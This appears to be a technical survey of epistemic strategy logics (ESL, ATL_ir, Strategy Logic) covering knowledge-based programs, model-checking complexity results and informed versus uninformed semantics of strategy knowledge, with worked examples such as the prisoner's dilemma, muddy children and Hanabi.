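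¬K_e¬(¬D_{e}∪σ(Ags) ¬◇through ∧ D_{e,σ(controller)} □safe).

Here Ags is the set of all agents. Both halves of the formula concern the same joint strategy, whereas in ATL two separate ability operators could each rely on a different strategy.

### Strategies that someone knows to work

To express that G has a strategy that H could identify by pooling its knowledge, one replaces e in the second operator with H:

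¬K_e ¬D_{H}∪σ(G) φ.

The subscript stands for the members of H together with the strategies of G. In the example of the door with a hidden code, let v be the visitor and o the owner, who can see the code. De dicto and de re knowledge then differ in where the knowledge operators appear and what they hold fixed.

| Claim | Formula | True? |
|---|---|---|
| v has a strategy that works | ¬K_e¬D_{e,σ(v)} ○open | yes |
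| v knows that it has one | K_v¬K_e¬D_{e,σ(v)} ○open | yes |
| v has a strategy that v knows to work | ¬K_e¬D_{v,σ(v)} ○open | no |
| v has a strategy that o knows to work | ¬K_e¬D_{o,σ(v)} ○open | yes |

If everyone in H must know that the strategy works, the second operator becomes a conjunction of D_{i}∪σ(G) φ for all i in H.

The obvious candidate for common knowledge, ¬K_e¬C_{H∪σ(G)} φ, is far too strong. When agents choose their strategies independently, it is true only if φ holds at every point of the system. This is because each step in a chain has to preserve only one of the listed components, so two steps are enough to connect any two points. The first step keeps the environment state, which preserves an agent's observation, and changes all the strategies to those of the target point. The second keeps one of these strategies and changes the state to the target's.

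Recall the door that opens when two people press the same button. It is common knowledge that "both press 0" works. But C_{1,2,σ(1),σ(2)} ○open is false, because the chains also lead to points where the two press different buttons. A variable solves the problem:

∃x C_H(e_σ(G)(x) → φ).

The chains now follow only the observations of H. Strategies may still change along a chain, but the formula tests φ only where G follows its strategy from x. For the door, x can be any global state in which both people's strategy is to press 0. Because every state is initial, any state on a chain also occurs together with these strategies, so the test covers every state the chains reach.

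The same form can express nested knowledge. ATOL could not express "both know that both know that the strategy works", but here it can be written as ∃x E_G E_G(e_σ(G)(x) → φ).

### Nash equilibrium through best responses

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Huang and van der Meyden express this without variables. They model a game between players 0 and 1 as an environment with one initial state. The players see everything and move once, after which the state never changes. Their strategies are deterministic. Let u_i be player i's payoff, V_i the set of payoffs that i can receive, and −i the other player. The formulas are:

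- U_i(v) = ○(u_i = v): player i will receive v.
- BR_i(v) = U_i(v) ∧ K_σ(−i) ⋀_{v′∈V_i} (U_i(v′) → v′ ≤ v): player i will receive v, and could not receive more against the other player's present strategy.
- BR_i = ⋁_{v∈V_i} BR_i(v): player i is playing a best response.

The operator K_σ(−i) holds only the opponent's strategy fixed, so it ranges over everything that i could have done instead. An equilibrium exists if the system satisfies

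¬D_∅¬(BR_0 ∧ BR_1),

which means that both players are giving best responses at some point of the system.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. Each cell gives the payoffs of players 0 and 1.

| | Player 1 cooperates | Player 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 0 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, player 0 receives 3. But K_σ(1) also covers the run in which player 1 cooperates and player 0 defects and receives 5, so BR_0 is false. If both defect, either player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 by switching, so BR_0 and BR_1 are both true, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

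Unlike the translation of ATL, these formulas require the game to start only in its real initial state. If the final states were also initial, a run could start in the state where player 0 has already received 5, whatever player 1's strategy. Then no strategy that gives player 0 less than 5 would count as a best response.

Best responses can serve as building blocks for other concepts. In a perfect cooperative equilibrium, which Joseph Halpern and Nan Rong proposed to explain cooperation, each player does at least as well as they could if the other always gave a best response. The formula is again ¬D_∅¬(BU_0 ∧ BU_1), where

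- BU_i(v) = D_∅ ⋀_{v′∈V_i} ((BR_−i ∧ U_i(v′)) → v′ ≤ v)
- BU_i = ⋁_{v∈V_i} (U_i(v) ∧ BU_i(v)).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is always to defect, and a player facing a defector can get at most 1. Any outcome that gives both players at least 1 therefore qualifies, including mutual cooperation as well as mutual defection.

### Knowledge-based programs

A knowledge-based program prescribes actions according to what an agent knows, as in "if you know that the receiver has the message, stop sending". Researchers have used such programs to derive optimal protocols for distributed systems and to plan the movements of robots. Agent i's program has the form

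do φ₁ → a₁ [] … [] φₙ → aₙ od,

where each test φⱼ has the form K_iψ. At every step, the agent performs one of the actions whose tests are true.

No machine can run such a program directly, because what an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, which depends on what the agents do, which in turn depends on what they know. A joint strategy α implements the program if, in the system where it is common knowledge that everyone follows α, α permits at every reachable state exactly the actions whose tests are true there.

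Let agent i now be the one who can press the alarm button. In each of these programs, i presses if the test is true and waits otherwise:

| Press if you know that the alarm … | Can i press in silence? | Can i wait in silence? | Possible behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| is silent now | yes | no | one |
| is ringing or will ring | yes | yes | two |
| will never ring | no | no | none |

Both pressing and waiting are consistent with the second program. If i's strategy is to press, i knows that the alarm will ring, so it is right to press. If its strategy is to wait, the alarm never rings, so it is right to wait. No strategy is consistent with the third program, because i should press exactly when its strategy is not to.

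Huang and van der Meyden express "the current joint strategy implements program P" as a formula. They assume that the environment records actions, so that did_i(a) is true just after i performs a. Then E○did_i(a) means that i's strategy permits a now. Let φ^$ be φ with σ(Ags) added to the group of every knowledge operator, so that K_i becomes D_{i}∪σ(Ags). The formula is

imp(P) = D_σ(Ags) ⋀_{i,j} ((φⱼⁱ)^$ ↔ E○did_i(aⱼⁱ)),

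where φⱼⁱ and aⱼⁱ are the jth test and action in i's program. It means that wherever the present joint strategy may lead, each action is permitted exactly when its test is true.

The change from φ to φ^$ is essential because everyone knows the joint strategy in an implementation, while the strategy space also contains all the alternatives to it. In the second alarm program, an agent about to press knows that the alarm will ring in the sense of D_{i,σ(i)}, but not in the sense of K_i.

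Two questions about a program now become questions about the strategy space of all uniform strategies:

- Does P have an implementation? Check ¬D_∅¬imp(P).
- Does φ always hold in every implementation of P? Check D_∅(imp(P) → φ^$).

If P has no implementation, the second formula is true for every φ, so one should check the first as well. Both problems are in PSPACE, although the number of candidate strategies can be exponential in the size of the environment. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi showed this in 1997 for the existence of an implementation. Huang and van der Meyden were the first to note it for verifying all implementations, but they add that the 1997 techniques would have been enough to prove it.

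Other methods look for an implementation instead of describing all of them. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) has the user replace each knowledge test with a Boolean variable, guess when it should be true, and use a model checker to compare the guess with what the agent knows. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) presents the first practical tool to automate the search. The tool in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) computes a least fixed point. If this leaves some tests undecided, the tool checks whether the partial result still leads to a solution.

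For agents with perfect recall, *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) proves that implementing a program amounts to finding a protocol that satisfies a corresponding specification. But even checking a guessed implementation is undecidable in general for such agents if the program never terminates.

### Common knowledge under one joint strategy

The formula imp(P) does not cover programs that test for common knowledge. Adding σ(Ags) to the group in C_G fails for the reason given above. A variable, which solved the problem for ability, does not solve it here:

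∃x(e_σ(Ags)(x) ∧ C_G(e_σ(Ags)(x) → φ^$)).

Suppose the carriage on the circular track starts at position 1 or 2 and both robots always wait. Position 0 is then unreachable. If the carriage is at position 2, robot 1 sees red and robot 2 feels a smooth floor. Each observation occurs at no other reachable position, so the carriage's position is common knowledge between the robots.

In the full strategy space, however, the carriage can reach position 0 when the robots follow other strategies. Robot 1 cannot distinguish position 0 from position 2, and robot 2 cannot distinguish it from position 1. So a chain can start at 2, pass through 0 under other strategies, and end at 1, where both robots again always wait. The formula with x checks the joint strategy only at the end of the chain, so the position wrongly fails to count as common knowledge. Such chains caused no error in the translation of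 ability because every state was initial, but here only the states that the joint strategy can reach should count.

What is missing is a way to preserve the joint strategy at every step. Huang and van der Meyden suggest an operator C_X, where X is a set of groups, defined as the greatest fixpoint of

C_Xφ ↔ ⋀_{G∈X} D_G(φ ∧ C_Xφ).

If X contains the group {i} ∪ σ(Ags) for each relevant agent i, every step preserves both the joint strategy and one agent's observation. ESL has no fixpoint operators, and Huang and van der Meyden know of no other way to express C_X in it, though they do not prove that none exists. They leave the extension to future work.

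### Shared strategies

ESL can follow Strategy Logic as long as each variable belongs to a single agent. The quantifier ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ becomes ∃x, and the binding (i, x)φ becomes

D_{e}∪σ(Ags∖{i}) (e_σ(i)(x) → φ).

The translation keeps the environment state and every other agent's strategy fixed, and switches agent i to its strategy in x. Huang and van der Meyden give the translation without a proof because Strategy Logic normally assumes perfect recall.

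The translation fails when two agents share a variable. In ESL, x stands for a global state with a separate strategy for each agent. The formula e_σ(2)(x) compares agent 2's current strategy with agent 2's strategy in x, but ESL cannot directly compare it with agent 1's. Huang and van der Meyden argue that sharing makes sense under imperfect information only if the agents have the same actions and observations. Otherwise, the logic must allow implausible bindings or complicate its quantifiers, as SLK does. The underlying problem, as Berthon and colleagues point out, is that when choosing a strategy is separate from assigning it to an agent, it is unclear whose observations the strategy may depend on.

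Formulas can still compare strategies through their effects. In an environment that records actions,

D_{σ(1),σ(2)} ⋀_a (E○did_1(a) ↔ E○did_2(a))

means that agents 1 and 2 may take the same actions in every state they can reach with their present strategies. But this is weaker than having the same strategy. If the carriage starts at 0 and both robots wait there, it never moves, so the formula is true even if one robot would push at position 2 and the other would wait. It also compares what the agents do in the same state, not how they respond to the same observation. To express that two network nodes run the same program, one would have to list the possible observations and actions and compare the nodes' responses case by case.

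## The cost of model checking with memoryless strategies, 2004–2018

ESL can express more than ATL_ir, but model checking it takes more resources, largely because more things can affect whether a subformula is true. The truth of a subformula depends only on the current state in ATL_ir, while in ESL it can also depend on the strategies in use, the values of variables and the rest of the run. The results below are for models that list all their states and for agents without perfect recall, since perfect recall combined with imperfect information makes model checking undecidable even for ATL.

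### Guessing strategies for ATL_ir

The model checking algorithm for ATL_ir is the guess-and-delete procedure from the first section, which Jamroga and Dix credit to Schobbens. It works from the innermost ability operators outwards and treats the answers for each one as a new atomic proposition. (For subjective ability, it checks the paths from every state that some member of the group considers possible.)

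For a memoryless agent i with objective ability at the two-press door, the formula ⟨⟨i⟩⟩□¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇open means that i can make sure it is never able to open the door. For the inner operator, "always press 1" opens the door from b, any strategy works if the door is already open, and no strategy works from a or the locked state. The algorithm therefore gives b and the open state a new label, "able". For the outer operator at a, it guesses "always press 1" and deletes the transitions for pressing 0. The only path left from a leads to the locked state and stays there, so "able" is never true on it. The formula is true at a because i can lock the door for good.

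The procedure makes at most one NP query for each state and ability operator, so at most eight in this example. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the input, so the problem is in Δ2P.

An algorithm cannot answer all the questions with a single guess, because the formula contains a negation. A working strategy is a short proof of ability, but there is usually no equally short proof that every strategy fails. Jamroga and Dix overlooked this when they first claimed that the problem was NP-complete. Their algorithm mishandled negation but was correct for formulas without it. For those formulas the problem is NP-complete, since an algorithm can guess all the strategies at once.

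### Puzzles as games

To prove the matching lower bound, Jamroga and Dix turn logical puzzles into games. Their starting point is satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true. An example is

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃).

A refuter picks one of the two bracketed clauses. A verifier then picks a variable from that clause and declares it true or false. The verifier wins if this makes the variable's literal in that clause true. When declaring the value, the verifier sees which variable it picked but not which clause it came from, so a uniform strategy must give the variable the same value in both clauses. The verifier therefore has a uniform winning strategy exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Without the uniformity requirement, the verifier could win even for x₁ ∧ ¬x₁, by declaring x₁ true in one clause and false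 in the other.

This shows that the problem is NP-hard. For Δ2P, Jamroga and Dix use a series of puzzles in which later ones depend on the answers to earlier ones:

- z₁: Is (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₁ satisfiable? Yes, if x₁ is false and x₂ is true.
- z₂: Is z₁ ∧ ¬z₁ satisfiable? No.
- z₃: Is (x₃ ∨ ¬z₂) ∧ (¬x₃ ∨ ¬z₁) satisfiable? Yes, if x₃ is false.

The game for z₃ contains the games for z₁ and z₂. If the verifier picks ¬z₂, play passes through a state labelled "neg" to the start of the game for z₂, and the verifier must be unable to win from there. With "yes" for the winning state, the formulas for the series are

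Φ₁ = ⟨⟨v⟩⟩(¬neg U yes) and Φᵣ = ⟨⟨v⟩⟩(¬neg U (yes ∨ (neg ∧ A○¬Φᵣ₋₁))).

The formula Φᵣ is true at the start of game r exactly when the answer to puzzle r is yes. Both the formula and the model stay small, and the construction needs only two agents who take turns.

ATL_ir is also hard to check in practice. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that experiments so far have confirmed the difficulty that theory predicts, and that progress depends on new algorithms and verification techniques.

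### Changes to goals, memory and models

Richer goals make the check after each guess more expensive. In ATL\*_ir, the goal can be any LTL condition, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. An intermediate logic, ATL⁺_ir, allows Boolean combinations of simple goals, such as "always p and eventually q". Bulling and colleagues give its complexity as Δ3P-complete. (Δ3P is like Δ2P but with a stronger oracle, which can answer questions of the form "is there a guess that survives every objection?")

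*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) shows that the complexity of model checking remains Δ2P for ATL and PSPACE for ATL\* when agents have a fixed number of memory states. A strategy for such an agent is a longer table than a memoryless one, but its length is still polynomial, so an algorithm can guess it in the same way.

Requiring uniform strategies can make model checking hard even for a single step. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is ○. For objective ability, its model checking problem is in P, since only the agents' choices in the actual state matter. For subjective ability, the problem is in P for coalitions of at most two agents and NP-hard for larger ones. Bulling and colleagues originally claimed that it was in P for coalitions of any size, but a later correction added the two-agent limit.

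The third agent makes a difference because it gives agent 1 a second partner. Suppose agent 1 considers another state t possible. It must act in t as it does in the actual state, but its partners may see something different in t and act differently. With one partner, an algorithm can choose a suitable action for each of the partner's observations separately. With two, the algorithm must choose actions that work together for each pair of observations, and one observation may belong to many such pairs. He and colleagues place the general problem between NP and Δ2P.

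The results also change if the model lists its states but describes the transitions by formulas. Bulling and colleagues report that model checking is then Δ3P-complete for both ATL_ir and ATL with perfect information. With many agents, finding what a team can force in one step already means searching exponentially many joint actions, so requiring uniform strategies no longer raises the complexity class.

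### Pairing every state with every joint strategy

An ESL model checking problem consists of an environment, a formula and a set Σ of joint strategies. Listing Σ could take exponential space, so Huang and van der Meyden describe Σ by a test for whether a joint strategy belongs to it. This test takes polynomial time when Σ is the set of all uniform strategies.

Their method for full ESL reduces the problem to ordinary temporal epistemic logic. It builds a transition system whose states are pairs (s, α), where α is a joint strategy in Σ and s is a state that the system can reach under α. The system can step from (s, α) to (t, α) if α permits a joint action that leads from s to t. (The definition in their proof omits the condition that α must permit the action, but their definition of the strategy space includes it.) At (s, α), agent i observes O_i(s), and σ(i) is treated as an agent that observes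 i's strategy in α. The knowledge operators of ESL then become ordinary knowledge operators.

Suppose an environment has 10 states and two agents, each with 5 observations and 2 actions. Each agent has 32 deterministic uniform strategies, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 joint strategies and up to 10,240 pairs of a state and a joint strategy. With 20 states and 10 observations per agent, each agent would have 1,024 strategies, and there could be about 21 million pairs. The number of pairs is exponential in the size of the environment.

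The formula grows too, because ordinary temporal epistemic logic has no variables. Each pair gets an atomic proposition that is true only at that pair. ∃x φ becomes a disjunction with one copy of φ for each pair that x could stand for. In each copy, e_i(x) becomes a list of all pairs with the same component i as x. In the smaller example, one quantifier produces up to 10,240 copies, and two nested quantifiers produce up to about 105 million.

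Model checking for temporal epistemic logic takes polynomial space. Since the new model and formula can both be exponentially large, the whole procedure takes exponential space, which puts ESL model checking in EXPSPACE.

### Storing an address in a strategy

Huang and van der Meyden also prove that model checking ESL is EXPSPACE-hard, even with a single agent and deterministic uniform strategies. They simulate a Turing machine whose tape has 2ᴺ cells, using an environment and a formula whose sizes are polynomial in N.

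A run of the environment describes the whole computation by listing the contents of the tape, cell by cell, at the start and after each step of the machine. Each cell takes up N + 1 moments of the run, one for its symbol and N for its address in binary. The symbol also shows whether the machine's head is there and what state the machine is in. The environment can produce incorrect descriptions as well as correct ones. The formula means that every run that correctly describes the computation reaches the accepting state.

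Most conditions for a correct description are easy to express, such as that addresses increase by one from each cell to the next. It is harder to express that each cell changes according to the machine's rules. With N = 20, the tape has 1,048,576 cells, and two successive descriptions of the same cell are about 22 million moments apart, so a formula that connected them with a chain of ○ operators would be far too long.

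A shorter way is to store the address in the agent's strategy. The environment contains N extra pairs of states, numbered from 0 and disconnected from the rest. In either state of a pair, the agent sees only the pair's number and can play 0 or 1. A uniform strategy therefore fixes one bit of the address for each pair. For N = 3, a strategy that plays 1 in pair 0, 0 in pair 1 and 1 in pair 2 stores the binary number 101, the address of cell 5.

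Let here(x) mean that the current cell has the address stored in the agent's strategy in x. If the machine's rules require the current cell to contain d after the next step, the condition is

∃x (here(x) ∧ ○(¬here(x) U (here(x) ∧ d))).

The variable x stores the current address, and the next cell with that address must contain d. The formula here(x) is short because it compares the address bit by bit. For each i, it checks whether bit i of the current address is 1 exactly when an agent with the strategy in x plays 1 in pair i. The agent's actions, and therefore its strategy, do not affect the run that describes the computation.

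### Quantifiers with CTL operators

The comparison of addresses needs both a variable and several temporal operators that follow the same run. Huang and van der Meyden prove that model checking can be done in polynomial space for two fragments of ESL that each lack one of these features.

Both algorithms work like a game between a prover, who defends the claim that a formula is true, and a challenger, who disputes it. If the game always ends after polynomially many moves, an algorithm can decide in polynomial space who wins, by trying the possible moves one at a time and reusing the memory.

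The first fragment keeps ∃x and e_i(x) but requires every temporal operator to directly follow A or E, as in CTL. The truth of a formula then depends only on the current global state and the values of the variables. The prover defends ∃x φ by naming a global state for x. The challenger disputes D_Gφ by naming a global state with the same components in G as the current one, and the game continues there with φ. The players need to track only the current global state and one global state for each variable, so they never have to write out all 10,240 pairs.

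Common knowledge is harder to check because a chain between two global states may pass through exponentially many others. A player who claims that a chain exists names its midpoint, and the opponent chooses which half to challenge. A chain through all 10,240 pairs needs at most 14 halvings. If the agents choose their strategies independently, a chain never needs to be longer than the number of states in the environment.

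### Strategy indices with full CTL\*

The other fragment has no variables, but it allows σ(i) in knowledge operators and all the temporal operators of CTL\*. A formula such as D_Gφ may now make a claim φ about an infinite run, with further knowledge operators inside φ. To check D_Gφ at a global state (s, α), the players proceed as follows:

1. The challenger picks a global state (t, β) that occurs in the strategy space and has the same components in G as (s, α).
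2. The prover writes a table with the truth value of each outermost knowledge subformula of φ in each state of the environment, assuming that the agents follow β.
3. The challenger disputes either φ or an entry in the table.

If the challenger disputes φ, the table supplies the truth values of its knowledge subformulas, leaving an LTL formula. LTL model checking then decides whether this formula is true on all runs that start in t and follow β. If the challenger disputes a table entry, the game continues with that subformula at the entry's state, still under β. The operator A needs no separate treatment because Aψ is equivalent to D_{e}∪σ(Ags) ψ.

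Suppose the carriage starts at position 0, robot 1 pushes on red and waits on blue, and robot 2 always waits. Then D_{1,σ(1),σ(2)} ◇K_1 pos1 is true. The challenger must choose the actual global state, because no other state has the same observation for robot 1 and the same strategies for both robots. The prover's table lists K_1 pos1 as true at position 1 and false at positions 0 and 2, which is correct because robot 1 sees blue only at position 1. The carriage moves to position 1, so the prover wins. Without σ(2) in the operator, the challenger could choose a strategy that makes robot 2 push on a rough floor. The carriage would then stay at position 0 forever, and the challenger would win.

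The table can be small because no agent changes strategy during a run. In an environment with 10 states, a table for three subformulas has 30 entries, whereas a table covering all 10,240 pairs would have 30,720. Model checking therefore does not necessarily need exponential space even when the number of strategies is exponential. Model checking this fragment is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL alone.

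### Passing an assignment between two strategies

The lower bound for the fragment with CTL operators cannot come from its temporal part, since model checking for CTL with ordinary knowledge operators is in P. Huang and van der Meyden instead encode quantified Boolean formulas, such as

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ γ,

where γ is a formula of propositional logic. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

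In the encoding, two agents see only what time it is, and each plays 0 or 1 at every step. An agent's strategy thus gives each variable a truth value, with the first action for x₁, the second for x₂, and so on. The translated formula sets the variables one at a time:

- ¬D_∅¬ chooses a strategy for agent 1, which sets x₁.
- D_σ(1) keeps this strategy and considers every strategy for agent 2. A further condition restricts these to strategies that give x₁ the same value, so only x₂ and later variables can differ.
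- ¬D_σ(2)¬ keeps agent 2's strategy and chooses a new one for agent 1, which must agree on x₁ and x₂ and which sets x₃.
- D_σ(1) then considers every strategy for agent 2 that agrees on the first three variables, and the formula evaluates γ with the values in agent 2's strategy.

The encoding alternates between two strategies because a knowledge operator can preserve a whole strategy but cannot preserve only its first few actions. It uses neither ∃x nor e_i(x), so strategy indices alone make the problem PSPACE-hard. In ATL_ir, an inner ability operator discards the strategies chosen for an outer one, so the inner operator cannot build on them.

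### Where the cost comes from

SLK also has strategy quantifiers and LTL-style goals, yet He and colleagues list both SLK and SLK_p as PSPACE problems for explicit models. These logics differ from ESL in what a quantifier can apply to. In SLK, the current state and the agents' strategies determine the whole run, so a formula's truth depends only on these. SLK_p allows many runs, but its quantifiers apply only to formulas that do not depend on which run is current. In ESL, ∃x can apply to a claim about the rest of the current run, as it does when the formula compares two descriptions of a tape cell.

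In the table, "tested" means that Σ can be any set of strategies with a membership test in the class shown. The lower bound for full ESL also requires Σ to include all deterministic uniform strategies.

| Logic | Strategies allowed | Complexity | Main source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL with perfect information | Any choice in each state | P-complete | The algorithm can settle each state separately |
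| ATL_ir without negation | Uniform | NP-complete | One choice applies to all states that look the same |
| ATL_ir | Uniform | Δ2P-complete | With negation, some guesses depend on earlier "no" answers |
| ATL\*_ir | Uniform | PSPACE-complete | Goals can be any LTL condition |
| SLK and SLK_p | Uniform for all agents that share a variable | PSPACE-complete | LTL goals, and formulas that alternate between "some strategy" and "every strategy" |
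| ESL with CTL operators | Tested in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | Inner operators can keep some strategies and change others |
| ESL with full CTL\* but no variables | Tested in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | LTL conditions alone are this hard |
| Full ESL | Tested in EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete | Variables can connect distant moments of one run |

A small change to ESL's variables could raise the complexity of model checking much further. The variables stand for global states, which may occur many times in a run. In their 2014 extended abstract, Huang and van der Meyden consider a variant in which a variable marks a single point in a run instead. Results for related temporal logics suggest that model checking for this variant would be non-elementary.

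## Who knows whose strategy, from 2018

In ESL, whoever writes the formula chooses whether an agent takes j's strategy into account, by adding σ(j) to the knowledge operator or leaving it out. Most other logics have only K_i, so its definition fixes this choice for every formula. In 2018, Maubert and Murano pointed out that researchers had made the choice in two different ways, usually without mentioning it. They called the two versions the uninformed and the informed semantics.

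Under the uninformed semantics, agent i considers a history possible exactly when it looks the same to i as the actual one. The informed semantics also excludes every history in which an agent departs from the strategy it is actually following.

Suppose agent a has a switch with two positions. Left lights a green lamp and right lights a red one. Agent a's strategy is to choose left, and agent b knows how the switch works. Sierra Miranda and Studer use a model of this shape to show the difference before a has acted:

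| Formula | If b knows a's strategy | If b does not |
|---|---|---|
| K_b ○green | true | false |
| K_b(○green ∨ ○red) | true | true |

An uninformed b must consider it possible that a's strategy is to choose right. If b cannot see the lamps, then even after a has acted, only an informed b knows that the green lamp is on.

### Strangers and teams

All the epistemic extensions of ATL and Strategy Logic that Maubert and Murano knew of were uninformed. Work on distributed synthesis from knowledge specifications is informed, but this is easy to miss because its formulas contain no strategy operators. Researchers write the specification in ordinary temporal epistemic logic and look for strategies that make it true in the system containing only those strategies' runs. K_i therefore ranges only over runs in which every teammate follows its strategy. Maubert and Murano credit Bernd Puchala with noticing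 this in 2010. The definition of implementing a knowledge-based program is informed for the same reason.

The uninformed semantics suits strangers, and also components that different people deploy separately, since each component often receives only its own program. The informed semantics suits a team that agrees on a plan beforehand. Fijalkow, Maubert and colleagues give two more cases in *Public and Private Affairs in Strategic Reasoning*. In a software project, each new process may have access to the processes already built. A person working with a robot, by contrast, may not announce their strategy or even know it themselves.

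The choice also affects which security results are reliable. Knowing a strategy only rules out possibilities, so an informed agent knows at least as many plain facts about what has happened as an uninformed one. It is therefore safer to assume that an eavesdropper is informed when proving that it never learns a secret, and that a receiver is uninformed when proving that it does learn a message.

Taken literally, the uninformed semantics means that agents don't know even their own strategies, since they consider histories possible in which they acted differently. Maubert and Murano think this can be right for an agent that carries out its strategy step by step and cannot look up what it would have done in other circumstances. If agents should know their own strategies, and never change them, it is enough to let them remember their own actions as well as their observations. If agent i saw and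 did the same things in two histories, a uniform strategy prescribes the same actions in both, so i followed it in both or in neither. Knowing the strategy therefore rules out only histories that i's memory already rules out.

### A set of known strategies for each agent

In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, Belardinelli, Knight, Lomuscio and colleagues (2021) made who knows whose strategy part of the model. Each agent a has a set A_a of agents whose strategies it knows. These sets can all be empty, so that nobody knows any strategies, or all contain every agent, so that everybody knows all of them. They can also describe cases in between, such as two agents who have privately told each other their strategies.

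Let χ be the assignment of strategies to agents and h the history so far. K_aφ is true at (χ, h) if φ is true at every (χ′, h′) that meets two conditions:

- χ′ gives the agents in A_a the same strategies as χ, and all strategy variables keep their values.
- h′ looks the same to a as h at every step, and in both histories the agents in A_a have followed their strategies.

Knowing a strategy can thus help an agent predict the future, through the first condition, and interpret the past, through the second. Earlier epistemic versions of Strategy Logic treated these two uses inconsistently. They kept χ fixed but let agent a consider histories in which other agents had departed from their strategies. Agents were therefore informed about strategies when predicting the future but not when interpreting the past.

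A game of matching pennies shows the problem. Player 1 lays down a coin with heads or tails up, then player 2 does the same, and neither sees the other's coin. The table shows whether player 1 always knows the result, whatever strategies the two players follow.

| Semantics | Before play, does player 1 know whether the coins will match? | After play, does player 1 know whether they match? |
|---|---|---|
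| Earlier definition | yes | no |
| Player 1 knows only its own strategy | no | no |
| Player 1 knows only player 2's strategy | no | yes |
| Player 1 knows both strategies | yes | yes |

Under the earlier definition, player 1 knows the result in advance but no longer knows it afterwards, despite having perfect recall. This problem affects Maubert and Murano's 2018 logic, among others, although that logic's decidable fragment excludes the formulas that would show the problem.

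Knowing strategies also changes what agents can achieve. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, the following formula is true, where x and y range over strategies:

∃y ∀x (1, x)(2, y) ○○match.

The strategy for y is to copy player 1's coin. Player 2 cannot see that coin, so the strategy is not uniform in the usual sense. But once player 1 has a strategy, only one side of the coin can be up, and player 2 can work out which. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues therefore count the strategy as uniform, because it never prescribes different moves for two histories that player 2 still considers possible.

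One can check uniformity only after every agent has a strategy, because the strategies determine what each agent can tell apart. The 2021 logic therefore assigns strategies to all agents at once, and the agents keep these strategies from then on. If agents could switch strategies midway, one would have to decide what the others know about the switch. The others might know only the new strategy and believe it had been in use from the start, or they might know the whole sequence of strategies. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues leave this question open.

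Model checking for their logic is undecidable even with hierarchical information, which follows from an earlier result on distributed synthesis by Ron van der Meyden and Thomas Wilke. Maubert and Murano's restriction on K_a does not make the problem decidable, because the truth of K_aφ can depend on what the strategies in play prescribe in other histories.

The problem is decidable with public actions, which leave agents unsure only about the initial state. For each agent a, the algorithm records which pairs of initial states a cannot yet tell apart, and updates the record after every joint action. It removes a pair if the resulting states look different to a, or if some agent in A_a would not have taken the action everyone has just seen had the system started from one of the two states.

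The muddy children illustrate this rule. Suppose child 1 sees that child 2 is muddy, so either both are muddy or only child 2 is. The father's strategy is to announce at the first step that someone is muddy if child 1 is muddy, and to announce the opposite if she is clean. He announces that someone is muddy. If child 1 knows his strategy, the algorithm removes the pair and she knows that she is muddy. If she doesn't know his strategy, the pair remains, which is why the father's code failed under the uninformed definitions.

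### Strategies that a quantifier gives away

Even a formula without knowledge operators can let one agent use another's strategy. Fijalkow and colleagues describe a cop and a robber who each choose left or right at the same moment. The robber escapes if the choices differ. In ordinary Strategy Logic the formula

∀x ∃y (cop, x)(robber, y) escape

is true, because y may depend on x. In effect, the cop has announced a strategy before the robber chooses. Fijalkow and colleagues call this the white-box semantics and propose a black-box alternative, in which a strategy introduced by ∃ may not depend on any introduced by ∀. The formula is then false.

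Their definition uses a game between Eloise, who defends the formula, and Abelard, who attacks it. Eloise picks the strategies for ∃ without seeing the ones Abelard has picked for ∀. The order in which they pick doesn't matter, so ∃ and ∀ can be swapped, and every block of quantifiers can be rewritten with all its ∃ quantifiers first. This reduces the complexity of model checking from non-elementary to triply exponential time for a large fragment of Strategy Logic that can still express Nash equilibrium.

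A third version has separate quantifiers for announced and private strategies. In an example with two cops, the robber is caught if either cop goes the same way as the robber. If the first cop's strategy is public and the robber's is private, the second cop can guarantee a catch by choosing the other direction from the first cop, but not if the first cop's strategy is private too. These logics assume that everyone can see the state, so only strategies can be hidden.

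### Knowing who knows

In the 2021 logic, the sets A_a are a fixed part of the model, so every agent knows who knows whose strategy. The logic cannot describe b knowing a's strategy without a being aware of it. In October 2025, Sierra Miranda and Studer replaced the sets with an information perspective, a set I of sequences of agents. If I contains ab, then a knows b's strategy. If it contains abc, then a knows that b knows c's strategy, and so on for longer sequences. Each agent always knows its own strategy.

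A state consists of the strategies χ, the perspective I and the history h, so agents can be uncertain about the perspective. Agent a considers a state (χ′, I′, h′) possible only if it meets the same kinds of conditions on strategies and histories as before, and I′ contains everything that a knows about who is informed of what. The language has K_a, C_G and ○ but no quantifiers over strategies, so it can express what agents know while they follow given strategies, but not what they could achieve with other strategies.

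The main example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build stacks that start with a 1, and may give each other a limited number of hints. Players a, b and c move in that order, and a sees that b has a 1 and c has a 2. If a tells b about the 1, b will play it. A better move, which Hanabi players call a finesse, is to tell c about the 2. If b infers that she must have a 1, she plays it and c follows with the 2, so one hint leads to two correct plays.

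In Sierra Miranda and Studer's simplified model, a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that she does not have one. Let p mean that b has a 1, and suppose that p is true and a has just given c the hint. If b does not know a's strategy, she must consider it possible that a would have given c the hint either way, so K_b p is false. If she knows the strategy, she can reason that a would have told her if she had no 1, so K_b p is true.

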